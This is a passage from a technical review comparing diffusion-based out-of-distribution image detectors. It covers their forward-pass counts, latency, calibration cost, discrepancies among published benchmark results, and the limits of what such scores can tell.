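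Barkley and colleagues say SCOPED needs an order of magnitude fewer evaluations than path-based methods. By their own convention, however, 2F + 2J equals about four forward passes, which is 2.5 times fewer than DiffPath needs. The single-level version needs five times fewer than DiffPath.

### EigenScore's count

Each subspace iteration in EigenScore uses two passes per eigenvalue, and the detector repeats the whole calculation for every noise draw at every noise level:

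$$\text{passes} = 2 \times \text{eigenvalues} \times \text{iterations} \times \text{draws} \times \text{levels}.$$

Computing three eigenvalues for 20 draws at each of five levels takes 600 passes per iteration. Shoushtari and colleagues say only that they run "a few" iterations. *DUO*'s total of 7,000 passes implies about 12, since $12\times600 = 7200$. Ten iterations would give exactly 7,000 if the code also ran one unperturbed pass per noised copy in each iteration. The 50 iterations that Manor and Michaeli used in most of their experiments would take 30,000 passes.

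The version tuned for each dataset pair takes 120 passes per iteration for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where it uses one noise level, and 1,200 for SVHN against CIFAR-100, where it uses ten.

Much of this computation seems unnecessary, since Shoushtari and colleagues got almost the same average AUROC with only one eigenvalue or only five draws. Combining these settings would reduce the number of passes from 600 to 50 per iteration, or from about 7,200 to 600 in total. They tested them separately, so the combined effect on accuracy is unknown.

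*DUO* describes its method as more than 30 times faster than EigenScore, but the 600-pass version of EigenScore would need only about three times as many passes as DUO. Measuring sensitivity at one noise level rather than three reduces DUO's count to 69 passes and its average AUROC from 0.897 to 0.890. Tripling the number of noise draws instead would raise the count to 581 passes and the AUROC by only 0.001.

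### Why equal counts can give different delays

DiffPath's ten passes took 0.29 seconds (29 milliseconds each), and DUO's 197 took 0.28 seconds (1.4 milliseconds each). A graphics processor can work on many small images at once, so a single 32×32 image leaves most of it idle. DiffPath cannot use the idle capacity for the same image because its steps must run in order. DUO can prepare all its perturbed copies in advance and process them in batches.

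A rough formula for the delay on one image is

$$\text{delay} \approx \max(L\,\tau_1,\; N\,\tau_2),$$

where $N$ is the total number of passes, $L$ is the longest chain, $\tau_1$ is the time for one pass on its own, and $\tau_2$ is the time per pass in a full batch. The values $\tau_1 = 29$ ms and $\tau_2 = 1.4$ ms come from DiffPath and DUO, so the formula fits those two automatically. EigenScore provides a separate check. Its chain is short, but each iteration contains 600 passes, so the second term is larger. The formula gives 9.8 seconds, close to the measured 9.48.

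The formula gives only 29 ms for GEPC, but the measured delay was 150 ms. GEPC's passes don't depend on one another, so the code probably ran some of them in sequence, and better batching could make it faster. DiffPath's 29 ms per pass may also be partly due to its code, since DDPM-OOD and LMD averaged 10 and 19 ms per pass. The measured delays therefore depend on the implementations as well as the methods.

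With these values of $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the processor can run about 20 independent passes in the time it takes to run one. MSMA, UFCOD and CFS should therefore take nearly the same time to score a single image, although MSMA and UFCOD use ten times as many passes as CFS.

Barkley and colleagues argue that SCOPED is substantially faster than DiffPath in practice because its evaluations are independent and can run in parallel. They are probably right, but they report no timings. SCOPED has no such advantage over MSMA or UFCOD, which can also evaluate their noise levels in parallel.

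### Screening a million images

Sequential steps matter much less when there are many images to score, because the processor can run a whole batch through the first DiffPath step, then the second, and stay busy throughout. The total number of passes then determines the time.

We assume that every method uses the same network on 32×32 images and that a pass takes 1.4 ms in a full batch. The last column uses the measured delays instead.

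| Score | Passes for a million images | Time in full batches | Time with one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPath | 10 million | 3.9 hours | 3.4 days |
| DUO | 197 million | 3.2 days | 3.2 days |
| EigenScore | 7 billion | 113 days | 110 days |

EigenScore's two times differ because its measured delay works out to 1.35 ms per pass, not the 1.4 ms assumed here. DUO and EigenScore already use the whole processor on a single image, so batching helps them little, but it makes DiffPath about 20 times faster.

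The better choice between DiffPath and DUO therefore depends partly on whether images are scored one at a time or in bulk. If each camera frame needs a decision as it arrives, the two methods would take equally long, but DUO would use 20 times as much processor time to screen an archive. On the same assumptions, SCOPED would screen the archive in 1.6 hours and CFS in 23 minutes.

### The one-off cost of calibration

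Every detector in the table except plain likelihood and LMD needs statistics from reference images before it can score an input, and those two still need reference scores to set a threshold. The compute required is roughly the number of reference images times the compute per image, plus any search for good settings.

At 1.4 ms per pass, CFS would need 70 seconds to process CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and DiffPath would need about 12 minutes. UFCOD stores only about 100 reference images, but choosing them by facility location requires features for the whole pool. If the pool is the full training set, computing those features also takes about 12 minutes. If the 100 images were chosen at random instead, computing their features would take under two seconds of network time.

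DUO calibrates on 500 ID images, and most of the work goes into choosing its decoder block. For each image, the procedure in *DUO* measures the original and four rotated or flipped copies at five noise levels, with 64 passes each time:

$$500\times5\times5\times64 = 800{,}000 \text{ passes}.$$

That takes about 19 minutes if each pass records every candidate block. Repeating the passes for each block would multiply the time by the number of candidates.

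At the measured time per image, EigenScore would take 5.5 days to process all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 79 minutes to process 500. A smaller sample makes sense because the detector uses only one mean and one standard deviation per noise level.

Training the diffusion model can take far more compute than calibration. MSMA, DDPM-OOD, LMD, EigenScore and DUO normally need a model trained on each new ID dataset, and *DUO* lists this requirement as a limitation when data are scarce or training is compute-intensive. DiffPath, UFCOD, SCOPED, GEPC and CFS can reuse one frozen model. Someone with many small detection tasks could therefore save more compute by avoiding retraining than by reducing the number of passes per input.

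### Access, memory and image size

All these methods need more access than an image-generation service normally provides. The user must be able to submit a noised image with a chosen noise level and receive the network's prediction. This access is enough for the likelihood bound, MSMA, DiffPath, UFCOD, GEPC, DDPM-OOD and LMD.

It is also enough for EigenScore, although finite-difference steps as small as Manor and Michaeli's need double-precision arithmetic, which is slower than single precision on most graphics processors. DUO's steps are 10,000 times larger, and changing their size from 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.15 left its average AUROC at 0.897, so DUO is probably much less sensitive to rounding.

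SCOPED normally needs software that can differentiate the network. Backward differentiation requires memory for every layer's activations, while forward differentiation computes the derivative during the forward pass and can discard earlier layers. Without either, SCOPED could estimate each Jacobian-vector product from one extra forward pass on a slightly shifted input, for a total of 4F, the same as 2F + 2J under the usual convention.

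CFS and DUO need the network's internal activations. For CFS, the second block adds almost no computation. Rouzoumka and colleagues count only extra noise levels as added computation. DUO's 192 sensitivity passes could stop at the chosen decoder block, so 197F overstates the computation DUO needs.

Every pass takes more computation on larger images. A 256×256 image has 64 times as many pixels as a 32×32 one, and the computation in a convolutional layer grows in proportion. In attention layers, which compare positions across the image, it grows even faster if they work at full resolution.

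Memory also limits how many passes can run together. At 256×256, DUO uses eight directions instead of 32 because its perturbed copies take too much memory, which reduces its count to $2\times8\times3+5 = 53$ passes. If each pass used the same compute per pixel, DUO would still do about 17 times as much work per image as at 32×32. Processing all 32 directions in smaller groups would also fit in memory but take longer.

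A large image also uses more of the processor in each pass, so running passes together saves less time. The delay on one high-resolution image therefore depends more on the total number of passes, and DUO would lose much of the time saving that lets it match DiffPath's delay on small images.

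## Head-to-head results and why published tables disagree

Published AUROCs for these detectors don't fit into a single ranking, because papers report very different results for the same method on the same data. Some of the largest gaps are between the comparison tables in the SCOPED and EigenScore papers:

| Detector | ID against OOD | SCOPED paper | EigenScore paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.390 | 0.944 |
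| DiffPath | SVHN against CelebA | 0.979 | 0.328 |
| Likelihood (NLL) | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.091 | 0.545 |
| Complexity-corrected likelihood | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.921 | 0.540 |

Barkley and colleagues copied their baseline results from Heng and colleagues. Shoushtari and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, and *DUO* repeats eight of their rows to the last digit. The baselines these four papers share therefore come from two sets of measurements.

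### DDPM-OOD and the choice of distance

The original DDPM-OOD ablation offers an explanation for the first gap. Graham and colleagues reported results for pixel error alone and for the full method, which adds the perceptual distance LPIPS. The two reruns line up with different columns:

| ID against OOD | Original, pixel error only | Rerun in DiffPath paper | Original, full method | Rerun in EigenScore paper |
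|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.402 | 0.390 | 0.979 | 0.944 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.775 | 0.636 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 0.795 | 0.990 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.703 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.642 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The rerun by Heng and colleagues differs from the pixel-only results by 0.05 on average and from the full method by 0.24, while the rerun by Shoushtari and colleagues differs from the full method by 0.03. Heng and colleagues probably measured mainly pixel error, although they describe DDPM-OOD as a test of perceptual quality. If so, 0.944 is the better estimate of the published method's performance.

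### DiffPath and an unexplained outlier

The DiffPath gap is harder to explain. Both groups used the official code with a model trained on CelebA, and their results differ by less than 0.04 on seven of the nine dataset pairs they both tested. The exceptions are CIFAR-10 against SVHN (0.910 and 0.729) and SVHN against CelebA.

The EigenScore paper's value of 0.328 for the six-statistic version on SVHN against CelebA is far below those from all other runs. Heng and colleagues got between 0.961 and 0.994 with four different source datasets, and a re-implementation by Rouzoumka and colleagues got between 0.946 and 0.965 with four different models. The EigenScore test used 500 images from each dataset, so sampling error is only about 0.02, which is too small to explain the gap.

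A difference in checkpoints (sets of trained weights) is a plausible cause of the disagreement over DiffPath. Shoushtari and colleagues describe using models trained with the EDM recipe, whereas Barkley and colleagues identify the original DiffPath model as a DDPM. Changing the checkpoint can reverse a result. In experiments by Rouzoumka and colleagues on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, a version of MSMA scored 0.859 with one CelebA-trained model and 0.278 with another. But the papers don't give enough detail to confirm that a checkpoint change affected DiffPath's results.

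Replacing 0.328 with 0.979 would alone raise DiffPath's average in the EigenScore paper from 0.784 to 0.838, slightly above EigenScore's average of 0.834 with fixed settings.

The likelihood results in the EigenScore paper also look doubtful. The complexity correction subtracts the size of the compressed image file from the NLL to remove the advantage of simple images. It changes the ranking drastically in the measurements by Heng and colleagues, but changes no AUROC in the EigenScore paper by more than about 0.02. This could happen if the NLL and the file size were in different units, so that subtracting the file size had little effect.

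### How resizing lets a detector recognise blur

A detector can separate two datasets by blur if researchers enlarge the images in only one of them, as DiffPath's resizing ablation showed. Enlarging an image from 32×32 to 64×64 leaves about three-quarters of its frequency components nearly empty, whereas a larger photograph shrunk to 64×64 fills them.

A small difference in each component is enough to separate the two kinds of image. Suppose the model expects fine detail a third as strong as the added noise. The Gaussian formula for the energy of the predicted noise then gives an image without that detail 10% less energy in each empty component. A 64×64 colour image has about 9,200 such components. If they are independent, the total energies differ by about seven standard deviations, so the detector can separate the datasets without responding to their content.

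In that ablation by Heng and colleagues, unequal resizing inflated seven of the twelve results. With an ImageNet model, correcting the resizing lowered the score for CIFAR-10 against Textures from 0.999 to 0.841, and for CelebA against CIFAR-10 from 0.998 to 0.807.

A similar problem probably explains DiffPath's near-OOD results in the EigenScore paper. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, DiffPath scored 0.993 against TinyImageNet but only 0.554 against CIFAR-100, although both datasets contain small photographs of everyday objects. CIFAR images are already 32×32, but Shoushtari and colleagues had to shrink the TinyImageNet images from 64×64, which concentrates their detail into fewer pixels.

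Earlier results support this explanation. Heng and colleagues reported an average of 0.607 for DiffPath with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as the OOD sets. If DiffPath scored about 0.58 or 0.59 on CIFAR-100, as in their main results, it must have scored about 0.63 on TinyImageNet. Slightly sharpening CIFAR-10 test images and checking whether DiffPath flags them would help test the explanation.

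The best published result for Canonical Feature Snapshots (CFS) should also be checked for inflation from unequal resizing. With a 64×64 ImageNet model, Rouzoumka and colleagues report an average of 0.962, including 0.994 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the pair on which such resizing inflated DiffPath's score most. They call their face dataset CelebA32, which suggests that the faces were already 32×32 before enlargement. If so, the high score would reflect better features rather than blur.

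### Tuning on OOD data

Some results also benefit from settings chosen with OOD examples. Choosing settings this way raised the average by 0.035 for EigenScore, 0.060 for single-level SCOPED and 0.023 for DUO. These gains are as large as many of the differences between competing methods. EigenScore's headline result included this advantage, whereas the SCOPED paper labels its corresponding figure an oracle and the DUO paper labels its figure a diagnostic.

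Barkley and colleagues say that they chose SCOPED's noise levels from ID data alone, while DiffPath's developers swept hyperparameters on OOD benchmarks. However, they picked CelebA as SCOPED's source dataset partly because it had worked well in earlier OOD experiments. Using CelebA instead of ImageNet raises DiffPath's score by 0.081 on the same kind of benchmark, so choosing a source dataset this way can matter more than tuning the noise level.

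### A controlled comparison

Rouzoumka and colleagues designed the Mutualized Backbone-Equated (MBE) protocol in May 2026 to remove some of these differences. Every detector uses the same diffusion model, preprocessing, data splits and scale of noise levels. They count network passes but let the number vary between methods.

The benchmark has twelve ID-OOD pairs. CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA each serve as the ID set, with the other two plus CIFAR-100 and Textures as the OOD sets. The comparison covers improved-diffusion models, which have numbered timesteps and predict noise, and EDM models, which accept any noise level and return an estimate of the clean image. The protocol matches noise levels across the two families by log signal-to-noise ratio, exactly for EDM models and to the nearest timestep for improved-diffusion models.

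Each table cell gives the improved-diffusion result followed by the EDM result. "Worst" is the lowest AUROC for each ID set, averaged over the three sets.

| Method | Average, CIFAR-10 model | Worst, CIFAR-10 model | Average, CelebA model | Worst, CelebA model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | 0.792 / 0.796 | 0.688 / 0.689 | 0.881 / 0.790 | 0.808 / 0.673 |
| DiffPath | 0.778 / 0.792 | 0.641 / 0.635 | 0.829 / 0.776 | 0.743 / 0.650 |
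| DDPM-OOD | 0.550 / 0.559 | 0.316 / 0.320 | 0.581 / 0.575 | 0.362 / 0.325 |
| GEPC | 0.616 / 0.774 | 0.546 / 0.600 | 0.749 / 0.745 | 0.650 / 0.648 |
| CFS | 0.887 / 0.916 | 0.799 / 0.814 | 0.908 / 0.928 | 0.827 / 0.846 |

CFS, the researchers' own method, has the highest average and worst-case result in all four settings. It needs few reference images. With 100, the CIFAR-10 models averaged 0.887 and 0.918. Replacing its diagonal distance with a nearest-neighbour distance raised the averages to 0.910 and 0.950.

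The worst-case figure hides some failures because it is an average. For CFS with the CIFAR-10 EDM model, the 0.814 averages its lowest scores of 0.989 for SVHN, 0.986 for CelebA and 0.468 for CIFAR-10. The 0.468 is for CIFAR-10 against CelebA and is slightly worse than chance. No detector did well on that pair with the CIFAR-10 models, and the best result was DDPM-OOD's 0.586.

The main comparison leaves out SCOPED and EigenScore. Rouzoumka and colleagues could not rerun SCOPED under suitably controlled conditions. They found EigenScore much more computationally demanding, and some of its public checkpoints and files did not produce reliable results. CFS's lead therefore does not show how it compares with EigenScore, which has a far better published result on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

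### What the re-implementations changed

The four competing detectors are re-implementations, which Rouzoumka and colleagues call "faithful ports". They keep the general idea of each method, but some of the changes affect what it measures:

- MSMA originally applies the network to a clean image. The new version adds noise first, so the added noise makes up most of the predicted noise and can hide differences between images.
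- DiffPath originally subtracts neighbouring noise predictions and then measures the size of the difference. The new version reduces each prediction to one number before subtracting, so it can miss a change in the path's direction.
- DDPM-OOD loses its perceptual distance and uses only pixel error.

The change to DDPM-OOD explains its very low scores. The changed version scores 0.132 and 0.124 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, close to the 0.148 that *DUO* reports for pixel reconstruction error alone. These scores are evidence about pixel error, not the published DDPM-OOD detector.

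The original MSMA was trained on the ID set, so a useful check on the new version is the case where CIFAR-10 is both the training set and the ID set. With the improved-diffusion model, the new version scored 0.646 against SVHN and 0.438 against CelebA, while Heng and colleagues got 0.957 and 1.000 when they ran MSMA. The added noise is one possible cause of this gap, but the model, noise levels and density fit may also contribute.

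A smaller experiment by Rouzoumka and colleagues gives a fairer test of their main claim, that internal features contain more useful information than the output. They trained a transformer-based diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and compared its internal features with its pixel reconstruction error, using one pass, the same checkpoint and the same noise level for both. Reconstruction error scored an average of 0.778 over the twelve pairs, while features from a late block averaged 0.891.

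This experiment also suggests that DDPM-OOD's one-sided test contributed to its poor results. Pixel error averaged 0.778 when scored with a density fitted to ID values, which can flag unusually low errors as well as high ones. DDPM-OOD used far more passes but a one-sided score, and it averaged 0.55 to 0.56. The models and noise levels also differ, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Results on nine shared pairs

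Averages over "twelve pairs" are not always comparable. Heng et al. and Rouzoumka et al. include Textures, while Shoushtari et al. and *DUO* use CIFAR-100 as a fourth ID set, which makes the benchmark harder. The two benchmarks share nine pairs, in which CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA are each the ID set against the other two and CIFAR-100.

The table gives averages over those nine pairs. The results in the first column come from each method's own paper, except those for MSMA, LMD and DDPM-OOD, which come from the DiffPath paper. The last column uses the CelebA models from the controlled comparison, with the improved-diffusion result first.

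| Method | Own or DiffPath paper | *DUO* | Controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | 0.969 | 0.969 | – |
| CFS, CelebA model | 0.929 | – | 0.905 / 0.921 |
| MSMA | 0.928 | – | 0.876 / 0.774 |
| EigenScore | – | 0.925 | – |
| DiffPath | 0.918 | 0.813 | 0.834 / 0.756 |
| GEPC | 0.908 | 0.856 | 0.757 / 0.743 |
| SCOPED | 0.892 | 0.803 | – |
| LMD | 0.868 | 0.816 | – |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.742 | 0.886 | 0.588 / 0.580 |

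DiffPath, GEPC and SCOPED all do best in their own papers and score between 0.05 and 0.11 lower in *DUO*'s comparison. GEPC's drop is even larger in the controlled comparison, although the same research group developed both the method and the comparison. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, for example, GEPC's score fell from 0.880 to 0.516 with the improved-diffusion model. Even a method's own developers can therefore get very different results after changing the checkpoint and some implementation details.

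DUO has the highest average here, but nobody outside its team has yet published a rerun. Its lead over DiffPath's originally reported average is 0.051, about the same as the smallest drop among the three methods above, so an independent comparison could easily change the ranking near the top.

### How much the source dataset matters

For detectors that reuse one frozen model, the effect of the source dataset depends heavily on the pair. The following results are for DiffPath-6D:

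| ID against OOD | CIFAR-10 model | SVHN model | CelebA model | ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.939 | 0.742 | 0.910 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.897 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.604 | 0.579 | 0.590 | 0.580 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.961 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.719 | 0.706 | 0.998 | 0.807 |

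In four of these five rows, the best model was trained on the ID set. The exception is CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where it was trained on the OOD set. A model trained on faces probably behaves differently on faces than on other images, and that difference can help the fitted density separate the two datasets whichever one is ID. Training on the OOD set doesn't always help, though, since the SVHN model is the worst at detecting SVHN images.

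CelebA therefore looks like a better general-purpose source than it is. On the six DiffPath benchmark pairs without faces, the CIFAR-10 model averaged 0.888, the CelebA model 0.883, the SVHN model 0.861 and the ImageNet model 0.857.

The controlled comparison shows the same effect for CFS. Switching from CIFAR-10 to CelebA models raised CFS's overall average, but on the six pairs without faces, the average fell from 0.874 to 0.835 for improved-diffusion and from 0.928 to 0.880 for EDM. A face model's lead on this benchmark therefore doesn't mean it will be the best source for inspecting X-rays or machine parts.

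### Near-OOD results

The choice of source hardly changes DiffPath's result on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which stays close to 0.6. Differences between families of methods are much larger. *DUO* gives the broadest comparison:

| Method | Family | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Average over all twelve pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | Likelihood | 0.558 | 0.480 | 0.584 |
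| DDPM-OOD | Reconstruction | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.817 |
| LMD | Reconstruction | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.771 |
| DiffPath | Path | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.784 |
| DiffPathV2 | Path | 0.535 | 0.483 | 0.810 |
| SCOPED | Norm and curvature | 0.553 | 0.446 | 0.756 |
| GEPC | Symmetry | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.784 |
| EigenScore | Posterior covariance | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.838 |
| DUO | Reconstruction and feature sensitivity | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.897 |

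For most detectors, the AUROCs in the two directions add up to between 1.00 and 1.17, compared with 1 for random guessing. EigenScore and DUO, which both measure how the network responds to small changes in the input, reach about 1.52 and 1.53.

DiffPathV2 does no better than DiffPath on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, although its own paper reported an improvement. Energy scores also do poorly on this pair, with 0.615 for MSMA and 0.547 for UFCOD. CFS reaches 0.60 to 0.70 across the controlled settings, so internal features alone do not solve the problem. Projection Regret is the strongest of the pure reconstruction methods, at 0.775.

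The evidence for EigenScore and DUO comes from overlapping research teams, and the controlled comparison includes neither method. An independent check of EigenScore's unusually good near-OOD result should use new checkpoints and the same three eigenvalues and five noise levels for every pair.

Near-OOD detection remains difficult with larger images. Rouzoumka and colleagues also compared CFS, MSMA and DiffPath using a single ImageNet model. All three had difficulty with NINCO and SSB-hard, two sets of photographs chosen to resemble ImageNet without sharing its classes. CFS had a clear advantage only on Textures, the far-OOD set.

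### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue that tuning and better models can't fix the underlying problem. They mainly criticize detectors built on classifiers. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that distinguish the two. An aeroplane may happen to have features that the classifier associates with one of them, so the classifier can be confident about it. An unclear photograph of a cat can make the classifier uncertain even though the photograph isn't OOD. Li and colleagues argue that generative models have fundamental limitations of their own.

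The objection applies to diffusion scores because none of them measures whether an input is OOD. For example, an ambiguous handwritten digit can have high posterior variance even though it is in-distribution.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. If a fraction $\pi$ of incoming inputs are OOD, with density $q$, and the rest have the ID density $p$, then

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x)+(1-\pi)\,p(x)} .$$

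ID data can provide an estimate of $p$, but they contain no information about $\pi$ or $q$, so even a perfect diffusion model of the ID data could not provide those two terms.

Barkley and colleagues reply that SCOPED uses the geometry of a generative model and can learn from a broad source dataset as well as from ID data. This is only a partial answer, because the network can learn useful features from a source dataset but not which differences from the ID data matter. DiffPath's results on faces show how much detection depends on whether the source dataset contains the relevant kind of image.

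A better reply is that a calibrated detector answers a narrower question correctly: is this score rare among ID inputs? Suppose an engineer sets aside $n$ ID images that played no part in building the detector, and flags any new input whose OOD score exceeds the $k$-th highest of theirs. If a new ID input comes from the same distribution, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

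With $n=500$ and $k=25$, this rate is just under 5%. The guarantee needs no assumption about $q$ and holds even if the diffusion model is poor. The rate is an average over possible sets of held-out images, so it can be somewhat higher or lower for a particular set.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed OOD inputs. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate accepts 95% of ID inputs, along with any OOD inputs that have similar scores. No score avoids this for every possible OOD distribution, so to choose one, the engineer has to decide which changes matter, such as scratches on a product or scans from a new machine, and test the detector on examples of them.

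The CIFAR benchmark contains the same ambiguity. CIFAR-10's truck class excludes pickup trucks, which are a class in CIFAR-100. The benchmark therefore counts a pickup truck as OOD when CIFAR-10 is the reference, but a user who wants to recognise road vehicles might reasonably want the detector to accept it. Unlabelled images of cars and large trucks don't determine which answer is right.
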